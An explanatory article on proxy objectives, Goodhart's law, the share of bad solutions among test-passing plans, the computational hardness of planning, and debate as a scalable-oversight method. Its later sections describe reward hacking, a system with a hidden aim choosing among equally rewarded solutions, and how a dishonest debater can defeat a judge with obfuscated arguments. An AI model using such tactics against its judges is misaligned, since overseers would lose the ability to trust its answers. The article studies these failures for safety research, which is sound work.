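# Approximate optimisation of proxy objectives and how common bad solutions are among acceptable ones

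## Proxies, plan spaces and what counts as a bad solution

A proxy objective is a measurable score that people use in place of something they want but cannot measure directly, or cannot afford to. Proxies are common in artificial intelligence. Developers train language models against a reward model, which is a second model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and they accept computer programs that pass a set of tests. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the usual reason, which is that people have to check an answer carefully to find out how helpful or accurate it is, and a trained predictor of their verdict costs far less. But an answer can earn a high score without being good. How often that happens depends on how the search for high scores proceeds and on how many of the high-scoring answers are bad.

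### A program that passes its tests

OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 wrote an incorrect program that passed every test for its task. The task came from HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 Python exercises with a handful of tests each, and asked for a function that converts a number x to another base. While x is greater than zero, the program divides it by the base, puts the remainder in front of the digits it already has, and continues with the quotient. For x = 8 and base 3, the first division gives quotient 2 and remainder 2, the second gives quotient 0 and remainder 2, and the program correctly returns "22". For x = 0, the loop never starts, and the program returns an empty string instead of "0". The tests missed this error because none of them used zero. Wang, Zhou and colleagues found it when they checked the passing programs by hand for *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation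 Errors* (2024).

ChatGPT's answer to another HumanEval exercise had a subtler flaw. The function had to return the elements that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. The program sorts them, but its last line converts the result to a set, a Python data type that keeps no order. The numbers happened to come out sorted on the benchmark's own inputs. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) exposed the mistake with a new input in which both lists were 6, 8, 1.

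The *plan space* is the set of all candidate solutions that a search could return, such as programs, proofs or courses of action. For the base-conversion exercise, it contains every Python program that takes x and a base. The *true value*, V, is how good a plan is by the standard people care about. Here it can be 1 for a program that is right on every input the exercise covers and 0 for any other. The *proxy*, U, is the score used in place of V, in this case the number of tests passed. The *threshold*, c, is the lowest score at which someone will use the plan, and an *acceptable plan* is one with U at or above c. GPT-3.5's program was acceptable but had a true value of 0.

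Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, use nearly the same set-up with different letters. A regulator has a goal G, sees only a metric M, and permits every state of the world in which M is at least c. Researchers in automated program repair, the field that builds tools to fix bugs without a programmer, describe the set-up in their own terms, calling a patch plausible if it passes the given tests and correct if it does what the software should do. *Program Repair* (2022) divides the search space into plausible patches and the rest, with wrong patches in both parts.

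The gap between the two words is unavoidable, because a finite test suite covers only some of a program's possible behaviour. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, add that a pass also depends on whether the tests' expected answers are right and whether the software that runs the tests reports the results accurately. They find the same problem in coding agents, which are AI systems that edit whole software repositories, write some of their own tests and revise their code after seeing the results. A test that influenced which patch the agent kept is part of U. Only a check held back until the agent has chosen its patch gives new evidence about V, and even that check may be based on the same misreading of the task as the patch.

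V is less clearly defined than the notation suggests. The task given to GPT-3.5 did not specify what to do with a negative x. Its program returns an empty string, while the reference solution printed by Wang and colleagues never halts, because Python's whole-number division of −1 keeps returning −1. Whether either behaviour is an error depends on whether the task includes negative numbers. Liu and colleagues resolve this by specifying the valid inputs for each exercise. Where value comes in degrees, people must also decide how low V has to be for a plan to count as bad. Any figure for the frequency of bad plans depends on such decisions.

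### The bad share

Candidates have to come from somewhere. The *base distribution* assigns to each plan the probability that it turns up before anyone selects on the proxy. If a language model writes the candidates, the base distribution is the model's own spread of outputs for that prompt; if a repair tool makes random edits to faulty code, it is the spread of programs those edits produce. The *bad share* is then the fraction of acceptable plans that are harmful or wrong, weighted by how often the base distribution yields them:

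bad share = P(bad | U ≥ c) = P(bad and U ≥ c) / P(U ≥ c)

An invented example with ten programs for the base-conversion exercise shows why the weighting matters. Suppose the suite has five tests (8 in base 3, 9 in base 3, 7 in base 2, 16 in base 2 and 5 in base 6) and a program must pass all five. The last three columns give each program's probability under a uniform base distribution and under those of two imaginary generators, X and Y.

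| Program | Tests passed (U) | Correct? | Equal chances | Generator X | Generator Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Loop with a special case for zero | 5 | yes | 10% | 36% | 1% |
| B. Recursive version of A | 5 | yes | 10% | 18% | 1% |
| C. Loop with no case for zero | 5 | no | 10% | 3% | 12% |
| D. List of the five expected answers | 5 | no | 10% | 1% | 2% |
| E. As A, but keeps only the last eight digits | 5 | no | 10% | 2% | 4% |
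| F. As A, but returns nothing for x above 10 | 4 | no | 10% | 8% | 16% |
| G. As A, but with the digits reversed | 3 | no | 10% | 8% | 16% |
| H. Converts to base 2 whatever the base | 2 | no | 10% | 8% | 16% |
| I. Returns x unchanged | 1 | no | 10% | 8% | 16% |
| J. As A, but drops the leading digit | 0 | no | 10% | 8% | 16% |
| **Bad share among A to E** | | | **60%** | **10%** | **90%** |

The programs, the tests and the threshold are the same in all three columns. If every program is equally likely, the bad share is 60%, because three of the five acceptable programs are wrong. Generator X produces an acceptable program 60% of the time and a wrong acceptable one 6% of the time, so its bad share is 10%. Generator Y produces an acceptable program 20% of the time and a wrong acceptable one 18% of the time, so its bad share is 90%. Counting programs gives the correct bad share only when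 every program is equally likely, and there is no such equal distribution over an infinite plan space, such as the set of all programs. A claim that "most" acceptable plans are bad therefore has no definite meaning without a specified distribution.

The bad share also depends on the check. If three passes out of five were enough, F and G would become acceptable and the bad share under equal chances would rise to five in seven. Adding a sixth test, with x = 0, would instead rule out C and D and lower the share to one in three. Generator Y would still have a bad share of two in three after that test, because E remains and Y writes E twice as often as A and B together.

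The base distribution also determines whether a score counts as a proxy. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, note that maximising the exact opposite of what people want would also make things worse, but nobody would call that the breakdown of a good measure. They therefore define a proxy by its correlation with the true reward over the situations and actions that some base policy (a standard way of behaving) produces. They think designers choose proxies in much this way, with typical behaviour in mind. In one of their examples, a traffic simulator, a few automated cars help to regulate a stream of human drivers. The aim is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive as they usually do, higher speeds go with shorter commutes, so speed is a sensible choice. The definition doesn't limit how far a proxy and the true reward may diverge in situations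 that the base policy rarely or never reaches.

### Four ways of getting a plan

Someone who has a proxy still needs a procedure that returns a plan. The simplest to define is exact maximisation, which returns a plan with the highest U in the whole plan space. It doesn't use the base distribution, except perhaps to break ties. In the table, programs A to E tie for the highest U, so an exact maximiser could return any of them. For most realistic plan spaces, the exact maximum is infeasible to find, so practical methods are approximate optimisers, which find high-scoring plans with no guarantee of finding the best one.

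Best-of-n draws n candidates from the base distribution and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With n = 1, this is the same as sampling from the base distribution. A larger n makes higher-scoring plans more likely to be selected, including plans that a single draw would almost never produce. In the table, the proxy score stops at five, so once one candidate has reached five, a larger n cannot improve on it. A reward model has no such obvious ceiling, and the best score keeps rising with n, past whatever threshold the user had in mind.

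Local search instead starts from one plan, changes it slightly, and keeps changes that raise U. The repair tool in *Program Repair by Fuzzing over Patch and Input Space* (2023) does this. It treats a patch that passes a previously failing test as progress and queues it for further mutation. Gradient training, the usual way of training neural networks, is also a local search. It makes a long series of small adjustments to the network's parameters, each in a direction that should improve the score, and so changes the distribution of plans that the network produces. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) contrasts this with best-of-n, which searches only near the starting model, while reinforcement learning (training by reward) modifies at each step the model that the previous step produced. The starting point and the steps taken therefore help determine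 where the search ends.

The remaining procedure tries candidates one after another and stops at the first acceptable plan, meaning the first with U at or above c. Many repair tools do this, and *On the Efficiency of Test Suite based Program Repair* (2020) measures their efficiency by counting the candidates that a tool generates before its first plausible patch. If the draws are independent, the expected number of candidates tried is 1 divided by the probability of an acceptable plan, which is two under equal chances in the table and five for generator Y. Independence also makes the chosen plan a random draw from the acceptable ones, weighted by the base distribution, so the chance that it is bad equals the bad share. This does not hold for a tool that tries candidates in a fixed order, because the order determines which acceptable plan it finds first.

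Wu and colleagues warn against comparing figures across these procedures, because one selects the best candidate from a large pool and another takes the first plausible patch found within a fixed budget.

### Goodhart's law and its variants

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, wrote in 1975 about monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone relies on them for control. Goodhart's law is now the name for the wider tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it measured once people optimise for it. Manheim and Garrabrant, who build on a scheme that Garrabrant published in 2017, separate four variants:

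- *Regressional*: the proxy equals the true value plus some error, so selecting for a high score also selects for a large error in the score's favour.
- *Extremal*: selection reaches plans with unusual scores, in a region where the relation between proxy and true value that held for ordinary plans no longer holds.
- *Causal*: someone acts to raise the proxy by a route that does not pass through the true value, as when a teacher alters the grades and the pupils learn nothing more.
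- *Adversarial*: another agent with goals of its own knows which proxy is in use and exploits it, as in the story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

Selection alone can produce the regressional and extremal variants, while causal failures need an intervention and adversarial ones need a second party. The variants often occur together, sometimes in unusual combinations in software. Wu and colleagues describe an audit of early repair benchmarks in which the PHP interpreter under repair was also used to evaluate its own tests, so a patch could in principle have improved its score by interfering with the evaluation.

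*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the taxonomy's adversarial class is too broad to be of much use, and that its regressional class does not resemble anything the original law was about. The second objection has some force. If the error is purely regressional and of the simplest kind, independent of the true value and normally distributed, a higher score still means a better plan on average, though not as good as the score suggests. That is a milder problem than optimisation that makes the outcome worse. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, in *On the strength of Goodhart's law*, note that recent formal work tries to make this distinction, between proxies that are still worth optimising and proxies whose optimisation damages the goal. Laidlaw and colleagues use the base policy as the threshold, and define reward hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that leaves the true reward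 lower than the base policy would have achieved.

### Two separate questions

Goodhart's law describes what happens as a search pushes U upwards. The bad share depends only on a base distribution, a check and a threshold, so it has the same value whether or not anyone searches. If a search draws independently from the base distribution and stops at the first draw that passes, its chance of returning a bad solution equals the bad share. With other search procedures, that chance can be higher or lower.

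Generator X in the table has a bad share of only 10%, but a local search can still end at a bad program. Suppose the search starts with an empty program and may add one line at a time. Each line that returns the expected answer to one test raises the score by one, while the first lines of a proper loop don't raise it at all. After five steps the search reaches D, the list of memorised answers, no matter how rarely generator X would have written it. The opposite can happen with generator Y. Nine in ten of its acceptable programs are wrong, but a search that starts one small edit away from A may well end at A. Optimising very little doesn't protect against a high bad share either. Someone who takes the first acceptable program from generator Y has hardly optimised at all, and gets a wrong one nine times in ten.

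Remedies divide the same way. Some restrain the search, such as the quantiliser, which picks at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution, ranked by proxy score. Others improve the check, as the test for zero does, but improving the check can also affect the search. Wu and colleagues observe that if the candidates are already fixed, an extra test can only shrink the set of accepted patches or leave it unchanged. If the tool searches again with the extra test in place, the test also changes which candidates the tool generates and takes time that could have been spent on other candidates.

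## Why the best-scoring plan usually cannot be computed

An exact maximiser has to find the plan with the highest proxy score, and trying every plan works only when the plan space is tiny. Thirty yes-or-no decisions already give about a billion plans, and each further decision doubles the number. Some problems have a shortcut, such as the methods navigation software uses to find the shortest route between two towns without checking every route. For many planning problems, nobody has found a shortcut, and there are strong reasons to think none exists.

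### NP-hard and PSPACE-hard problems

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as n² or n³ for an input of n symbols. Computer scientists call such algorithms efficient. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. One NP problem is deciding whether a partly filled Sudoku grid of any size has a solution. Finding out may take very long, but a correctly completed grid proves that the answer is "yes", and a computer can check it quickly.

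A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would yield an efficient algorithm for every problem in NP. It is NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Thousands of practical problems in scheduling, routing and design are NP-hard, and nobody has found an efficient algorithm for any of them. Most researchers therefore believe that P and NP differ, though nobody has proved it.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, because a computer can try candidate proofs one at a time, reusing the same memory. The hardest problems in PSPACE are called PSPACE-complete, and researchers assume, also without proof, that these are even harder than the NP-complete ones.

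### Planning towards a goal

Classical planning is the search for a sequence of actions that leads from a known starting state to a goal, when every action has a predictable effect. In its simplest form, called STRIPS after an early planning program, a state is a list of conditions that are each true or false. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the action can be taken, and postconditions, which hold afterwards. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) proved that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete, even if every action has only two preconditions and two postconditions.

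Planning is hard partly because a problem with a short description can require an enormous plan. For example, suppose a row of switches starts with all of them off. A switch can be turned on only when every switch to its right is on, and turning it on turns all of those off. Getting three switches on takes seven actions, because the row has to go through the binary numbers from 001 to 111. Getting thirty on takes more than a billion. Deciding whether such a plan exists still takes little memory. Bylander's algorithm tries each state as a halfway point and then checks the two halves in the same way, so a plan of a billion steps takes about thirty rounds of halving. Bylander also showed that planning is as hard as any other problem in PSPACE, by turning each step that a memory-limited computer might take into an action. A planner that always gave the right answer could therefore predict the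 result of any such computation.

Planning is hard relative to the length of the problem's description, not the number of states. Helmert (2009) points out in *Computational complexity of classical planning* that planning takes only polynomial time in the number of states. But n true-or-false conditions describe up to 2ⁿ states, so an algorithm that visits them all can take time exponential in the length of the description.

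An acceptable plan can be easy to find even when the best one is not. If every action has one postcondition and no action requires a condition to be false, Bylander's algorithm finds a plan in polynomial time. A slightly modified version of the blocks world, a classic exercise in stacking toy blocks, meets this restriction, since a planner can always take every stack apart and then build the required stacks from the table up. But Bylander cites two earlier proofs that finding the plan with the fewest moves in the blocks world is NP-hard. The boundary between easy and hard planning problems is also not fully known. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS_1^1*, study actions with a single precondition and a single effect, for which planning is NP-hard but not known to be NP-complete.

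Most real planners also don't know exactly what state they are in. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) analysed a model in which actions have random effects and earn rewards, and the planner wants the policy (the rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected reward. If the planner always sees the current state, an algorithm can compute the best policy in time polynomial in the number of states. If it sees only part of the state, the problem is PSPACE-complete. The best action may then depend on everything the planner has observed so far, and with two possible observations at each step, thirty steps allow about a billion histories. If the planner sees nothing, the problem is NP-complete, because the policy is a fixed list of actions. The paper also showed that even unlimited computation in advance would most likely not let an efficient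 program act optimally under partial observation.

### A score made of three-part conditions

When the best plan is out of reach, finding one that is guaranteed to score nearly as well can also be infeasible. This can happen with an *oversight objective*, a proxy that comes from people or AI systems judging the work. Suppose a plan consists of yes-or-no decisions, and reviewers score it by how many conditions on a checklist it meets. Each condition has three parts, about three different decisions, and holds if at least one part does. For three drugs that are dangerous together, a condition might read "leave out A, or leave out B, or leave out C". Finding the plan that meets the most conditions is the problem known as MAX-3SAT.

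Making each decision by coin toss meets 7/8 of the conditions on average, or 875 out of 1,000. This is because a condition fails only if all three of its parts fail, which has probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. A computer can do at least as well without relying on chance. It takes the decisions one at a time, works out for each option how many conditions would hold on average if the remaining decisions were made by coin toss, and picks the option with the higher average. This average never falls from one decision to the next, so the finished plan meets at least 7/8 of the conditions.

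Unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 7/8 by any fixed margin, however small. Håstad (2002) proved this in *Some optimal inapproximability results*. The strongest earlier result had ruled out only guarantees above about 96%. *Approximating Satisfiable Satisfiability Problems* notes that the limit holds even for checklists where some plan meets every condition.

This theorem limits how well efficient algorithms can do. It is NP-hard to distinguish checklists that some plan meets in full from those on which no plan meets more than 89% of the conditions. Suppose an efficient algorithm always found a plan meeting at least 90% of the conditions whenever all of them could be met together. Given a checklist of either kind, its plan would reach 90% exactly when the checklist could be met in full, so running the algorithm and counting the conditions met would solve an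 NP-hard problem efficiently.

The hard part is showing that no easy test separates the two kinds. Håstad built on the PCP ("probabilistically checkable proofs") theorem. Under this theorem, any proof that a computer can check efficiently can be rewritten in a longer form that a checker can test by reading a few randomly chosen symbols. A correct proof passes every spot check, while any attempt to prove a false claim fails a fixed fraction of them. Writing the spot checks as conditions produces checklists with the required gap between perfect and mediocre.

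The best guarantee an efficient algorithm can give varies between problems. One problem is to divide a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A known efficient algorithm always reaches at least about 88% of the best possible number, and Håstad proved that guaranteeing more than 16/17, or about 94%, is NP-hard. Another problem is to satisfy as many equations as possible from a list, where each equation requires either an odd or an even number of three decisions to be "yes". If a plan exists that satisfies every equation, ordinary algebra finds one efficiently. Making the decisions by coin toss satisfies half the equations on average, but if even a tiny fraction of them conflict with the rest, guaranteeing noticeably more than half is NP-hard.

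Even a guarantee on the score would not show that the plan is safe, because the score doesn't identify which conditions fail. Suppose a doctor may treat a mild complaint with any combination of the drugs A, B and C, which makes eight plans. Each three-part condition rules out exactly one plan; the condition quoted above fails only when the patient gets all three drugs. If the checklist has seven conditions, one ruling out each plan except A alone, then A alone scores seven and every other plan scores six. Six of the conditions concern cost and convenience, so breaking one of them does little harm, but the plan that gives all three drugs also scores six and may kill the patient.

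A plan that meets 95% of 1,000 conditions fails 50, and if 50 of the conditions concern safety, the plan may fail all of those. Even if only ten conditions concerned safety and the 50 failures fell at random, a plan would break at least one safety condition about 40% of the time. A search that trades safety against other conditions could do worse than random, because safety conditions often rule out easier ways to meet the others. Giving safety conditions extra weight lowers this risk, but a plan can still make up for breaking one by meeting other conditions, unless each safety condition outweighs everything the plan could gain by breaking it.

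A better remedy is available when there are few safety conditions and someone has identified which conditions they are. If each of ten conditions has three parts, and any one true part satisfies the condition, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways to choose one part from each. A computer can go through all these combinations, discard the contradictory ones, and search for a plan with a good score among those that satisfy one of the remaining combinations. With hundreds of safety conditions, this method takes far too long, and deciding whether any plan meets them all is NP-complete. The method also offers no protection against a danger that nobody wrote down.

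### Local optima

Local search looks only for a plan that no small change improves, called a local optimum, but even this can be hard to find. The class PLS (polynomial local search) covers problems in which a computer can efficiently score any plan and look for a small change that improves it. A local optimum always exists, because a search through finitely many plans cannot improve for ever. But as with the row of switches, the search may take a billion small improvements to reach one. For the hardest problems in PLS, nobody knows an efficient way to find a local optimum, even by methods other than step-by-step improvement. One of these problems is finding a delivery tour that a standard set of small rearrangements cannot shorten.

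Gradient descent, the local search used to train neural networks, lowers an error step by step in a continuous space. In *The Complexity of Gradient Descent*, Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues (2020) recall that no efficient algorithm can find even a local minimum in general unless P equals NP, and that even checking whether a point is a local minimum is hard. Gradient descent therefore stops at a point where its next step would change almost nothing. That point may be a minimum, but it could also be a saddle point, where the error falls in some directions and rises in others.

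On a bounded region such a stopping point always exists, and a computer can easily recognise one. Finding one therefore cannot be NP-hard unless NP equals co-NP, which researchers think is false. Fearnley and colleagues showed that the problem is nevertheless among the hardest in CLS (continuous local search), even with only two variables. They also proved that CLS consists of exactly the problems in both PLS and PPAD. PPAD includes the problem of finding equilibria in games, which matters for training AI systems against each other in a debate. Experts believe PLS and PPAD each contain problems with no efficient algorithm.

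This result has limited bearing on practice because the hardness appears only at exponentially fine precision. At ordinary precision, gradient descent reaches a stopping point in polynomial time, with any number of variables. The standard bound on its steps grows with the inverse square of the allowed error, so going from three decimal places to six multiplies the bound by a million. At hundreds of decimal places the bound is impractically large, but nobody trains a neural network to that precision. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that training will fail to settle somewhere, though settling is not evidence that the resulting plan scores well, let alone that it is a good plan.

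Predicting where a search will settle is a separate problem. Fearnley and colleagues cite a proof that one form of gradient descent can carry out any computation in PSPACE, so in the worst case predicting its outcome is as hard as solving a planning problem. They distinguish this difficulty from that of the underlying task. The simplex method, a standard way of solving linear optimisation problems, can also carry out any such computation, yet other algorithms solve those problems in polynomial time. Experiments are therefore a better guide than complexity theory to what local search tends to find in practice.

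### The cost of judging and agreeing

Scoring a candidate is often hard, though all these results except those about policies assume it is easy. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* considers planners who see only part of the state and must use a policy with a short description. Calculating the expected reward of a single such policy is complete for PP, a class between NP and PSPACE, and finding the best one is harder.

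Far fewer plans can be scored when the score is a human judgement. A computer that scores a plan in a microsecond can go through a billion plans in less than twenty minutes, while a reviewer who needs one minute for each would take about 2,000 years without a break. A reward model can score many more plans than a reviewer can, but its errors become part of the score.

People must also agree, at least roughly, on what they want from the plan. Nayebi (2025) studied how much communication this takes in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, and the published version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), gives lower bounds. In his model, N agents, some human and some AI, exchange messages about M objectives, each of which assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each of D possible states of the world. The agents may start with different beliefs about how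 likely the states are, and ν measures the distance between those beliefs. They agree when, with high probability, their expected values for every objective are within ε of one another. For the bounds measured in bits, Nayebi assumes perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power and noiseless messages, reasoning that real agents would find agreement at least as hard.

| Way of communicating | Further assumptions | Worst-case cost at least proportional to |
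|---|---|---|
| Any protocol | None | M N² log(1/ε) bits |
| "Smooth" protocols | The agents' final beliefs lie less than half as far apart as their initial ones | M N² (ν + log(1/ε)) bits |
| Protocols with gradual updates | Each bit shifts the odds by a limited factor, and the agents first construct shared initial beliefs in a particular way | M N² (Dν + log(1/ε)) bits |
| Sampling protocols | The agents have limited computing power and learn about one another by drawing samples | 1/ν samples before the first message |

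Nayebi concludes from the first bound that encoding all human values is intractable, but whether it is depends on the number of objectives, M. The bound is linear in M, so 1,000 objectives require a hundred times as much communication as ten, which is a lot but still feasible. The requirement becomes prohibitive if M is itself exponential, as it would be if every state of a large world needed its own objective. Each bound also holds only for the worst case. Nayebi proves that some objectives and initial beliefs require this much communication, but people who already agree on most things may need far less.

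The sampling bound is easier to relate to everyday oversight. If two agents disagree only about a state that turns up once in a million draws, they need on the order of a million samples to notice. A reviewer who looks at 100,000 random cases will miss that state nine times out of ten, and reviewing a million cases at one minute each would take almost two years of nonstop work. Nayebi makes the required number of samples exponential in D by choosing a state whose probability shrinks exponentially as D grows. If the probability were instead 1/D, the bound would be only about D samples.

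He also infers that reward hacking is inevitable in large state spaces, because finite samples don't cover rare, harmful states well enough. But the sampling bound shows only that a proxy can be wrong about a rare state without anyone noticing. A system must also reach that state before it does harm. Random behaviour would almost never reach it, but a search for high scores might if the proxy happens to overrate the state, depending on how the search works.

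Nayebi calculates that two agents with limited computing power, one objective and loose tolerances might need roughly 10 to the power of 10¹³ basic operations to guarantee agreement while closely imitating ideal reasoners. That is far more than the number of atoms in the universe, but it is an upper bound for one particular protocol, and a better protocol could need far fewer operations. Agreement also would not show that the agents are right, because agents who share a mistake would agree immediately.

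### Worst cases and ordinary cases

An engineer may object that these are all worst-case results. NP-hardness rules out an efficient algorithm that solves every instance, but users rarely need the best plan, and Bylander accepts heuristics that solve most instances as valid when partial or approximate solutions will do. His proof constructs planning problems that simulate a computer step by step, and few delivery scheduling problems have that structure. Programs for solving NP-complete problems work well enough that Edelkamp and colleagues use one to study the hardness of planning. Language models write working programs and find mathematical proofs, although neither task has an efficient method that always succeeds.

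The objection is right about capability. Hardness results don't show that AI systems will be bad at planning or unable to find harmful plans. Even when the best-scoring plan can't be computed, a search only has to find one dangerous plan with a good score, and on a given problem that plan may be easy to find.

Hard instances are not always rare, either. Cryptography depends on producing problems that are almost always hard, and Fearnley and colleagues cite a proof that, under a cryptographic assumption, CLS contains hard problems too. But those instances are also artificial, and nobody knows in general how often finding the plans people want from AI systems requires solving a hard instance.

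For safety, how often a solver fails matters less than what happens after it fails. A solver that succeeds on 99.9% of problems and runs 10,000 times a day fails about ten times a day. If it reports that it ran out of time, its user can ask a person or do nothing. But an approximate optimiser usually returns the best plan it has found so far, and a plan that scores 95 out of 100 looks much the same whether it lost five points for its wording or for a lethal dose. A good average on past problems is also weak evidence of how the solver will do on different kinds of problems, which a capable system is likely to receive.

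A safety guarantee can avoid much of this difficulty if it applies to the returned plan instead of the search. If the requirements are written conditions, a computer can quickly check whether a plan meets them, no matter how hard the plan was to find. Proving that no better plan exists is usually much harder, but safety rarely requires that proof. The guarantee still needs a list of conditions that covers the serious harms, a check that is accurate on plans chosen for their high scores, and a safe fallback for when the search finds nothing that passes. Nayebi similarly recommends keeping the set of objectives small and concentrating testing on the states where a mistake would be most dangerous.

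Where no quick check exists, a guarantee has to rest on assumptions about the problem, much as planning became easy once Bylander restricted the actions. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, calls for such assumptions. For example, one proof about debate between AI systems relies on an algorithm that takes exponential time, and the agenda raises the question of whether natural conditions would allow a polynomial one. It also notes that exact probabilistic reasoning over many connected variables takes exponential time in general, so formal results will probably have to use a weaker definition of success. Even when a check works as intended, several solutions may earn the same reward, and a system with a hidden aim could choose among them to serve that aim. The agenda calls for ways to prove that the system has chosen arbitrarily.

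## Why training need not reach the honest equilibrium of a debate

People cannot read every line of every software change that a system writes during training, and they may be unable to judge a long scientific argument at all. *Scalable oversight* is the search for ways to supervise AI systems accurately on such tasks. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) distinguishes two aims: training a system in a way that makes honesty its best policy, and catching a finished system when it says something false. The most widely known proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other and a less capable judge picks the winner. Training pushes both debaters to win the judge's verdict, which is an oversight objective.

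Theorems about debate describe its equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither debater can gain by changing only its own. Under certain conditions, debaters at equilibrium almost always give correct answers. But training is an approximate search, so it can end at a different pair of strategies.

### What optimal play requires

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two systems, Alice and Bob, each answer the same question. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge decides who said the most useful true things. One debater's win is the other's loss. If the question is where to go on holiday, Alice might say Alaska and Bob might say Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only one line of argument,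 between opponents who each gain by exposing the other's weakest point. After training, a system can answer without a debate, so the honesty of those answers depends on its training.

The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues support this claim with a theorem. With a single adviser, a polynomial-time judge can settle NP questions, because the adviser can hand over a proof. With two opposed advisers, the judge can settle every question in PSPACE if both play optimally. This is because any PSPACE problem can take the form of a game with a polynomial number of turns, in which the answer is "yes" exactly when Alice has a winning reply to everything Bob might say.

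One example from Irving and colleagues is counting the prime numbers with at most n binary digits. Alice states a total and a count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the half counts is wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after about n rounds they reach a single number, which the judge can test. If Bob always picks a wrong half, Alice loses by lying, so she does best by telling the truth. But Bob can only be sure of picking a wrong half if he knows how many primes it contains. The best counting method they cite takes about 2^(n/2) steps, which for n = 1,000 is far more than any computer could perform. If Alice has miscounted by one number and Bob guesses at every split, he finds that number about once in 2ⁿ debates, so Alice no longer has a reason to be honest, even though the question, the judge and the rules are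 the same.

The theorem in Irving and colleagues' 2018 paper assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. They called it an analogy because they did not expect practical machine learning to solve all of PSPACE. They hoped that self-play, in which a system trains against copies of itself, would find approximate equilibria as it had in Go. Their only experiment was a small one in which two agents took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that saw nothing else of the image. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) notes that the 2018 paper mentions the zero-sum game only briefly, without formalising or analysing it.

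### One bad step in a long argument

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what happened when people debated physics questions under rules like these. Dishonest debaters found several ways to cheat, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, a debater could make a vague statement and later claim that it had meant whatever was convenient, so the researchers let the opponent question a copy of the debater saved at the time of the statement. They found no remedy for the *obfuscated arguments problem*, in which a dishonest debater builds an argument that both sides know is wrong, but neither can find the mistake.

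Suppose, for example, that Alice claims 8,633 is prime. Her argument has 91 steps, each claiming that a different number from 2 to 92 does not divide 8,633. (Larger numbers need no step, because 93 × 93 is more than 8,633.) Bob knows that she is wrong because dividing 2 to the power 8,632 by 8,633 does not leave a remainder of 1, as it would if 8,633 were prime. But this calculation gives no hint of which number divides 8,633. Bob has to challenge one of the 91 steps, and only the step for 89 is false, since 89 × 97 = 8,633. If he picks at random, then 90 times out of 91 the judge checks a true statement and Alice wins.

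Bob could check every step for a number this small. If the number had several hundred digits, he could still show quickly that it is composite, but no known method would find its factors in a reasonable time. Lying takes Alice almost no effort, because she doesn't need to know the factors either.

The trick also works without arithmetic. To defend a false claim F, Alice can pick another claim A that neither debater can settle and that is about as likely to be true as false. She asserts "A is true" and "if A is true, then F is true". One of these must be false, but nobody can tell which without settling A. Barnes and Christiano show how to split both statements again with further unsettled claims, so that after each round exactly one statement in the whole argument is false. Ten rounds give 1,024 statements. Alice needs only one new unsettled claim per round, because she only has to defend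 the statement that Bob has challenged.

A judge could protect against this by distrusting every long argument in which one mistake would be fatal, but many honest arguments are like that too. If Bob uses a test to prove that a number is composite, he has to justify the test through a series of lemmas, and a dishonest Alice can reply that one of the lemmas must be wrong, though she can't say which. In both debates, one side says a flaw is unlikely, the other says there must be one somewhere, and the step the judge checks turns out to be right. Barnes and Christiano doubt that the factoring example itself would fool anyone, since Bob could explain that factors are hard to find and lemmas are easier to check. In the physics arguments, they found no comparable way to tell which side was honest.

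Two partly written honest arguments about physics already had around 30 steps each, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater. On any final step, the debaters differed by at most roughly 100% against 96%. Such a gap matters in a long argument because if all 30 steps must hold and each has an independent 96% chance of being true, the whole argument has only a 29% chance of being sound.

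Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters run in polynomial time, people can trust debate only on questions in MA, a class like NP except that the checker may use random numbers. The argument therefore has to be short enough for a debater to write out in full. MA falls far short of PSPACE, the class in the original theorem.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, accepts that restriction and changes the rules of debate to make honesty feasible within it. In the original framework, an honest debater might have to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. Under the new rules, the side arguing for the correct answer always has a strategy that takes only a polynomial number of steps and earns the larger expected payoff, even against an opponent who uses exponentially many. But the debaters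 must write out the whole argument in steps that a human could judge. For a large software change, that means documenting how and why every piece works and answering every plausible criticism.

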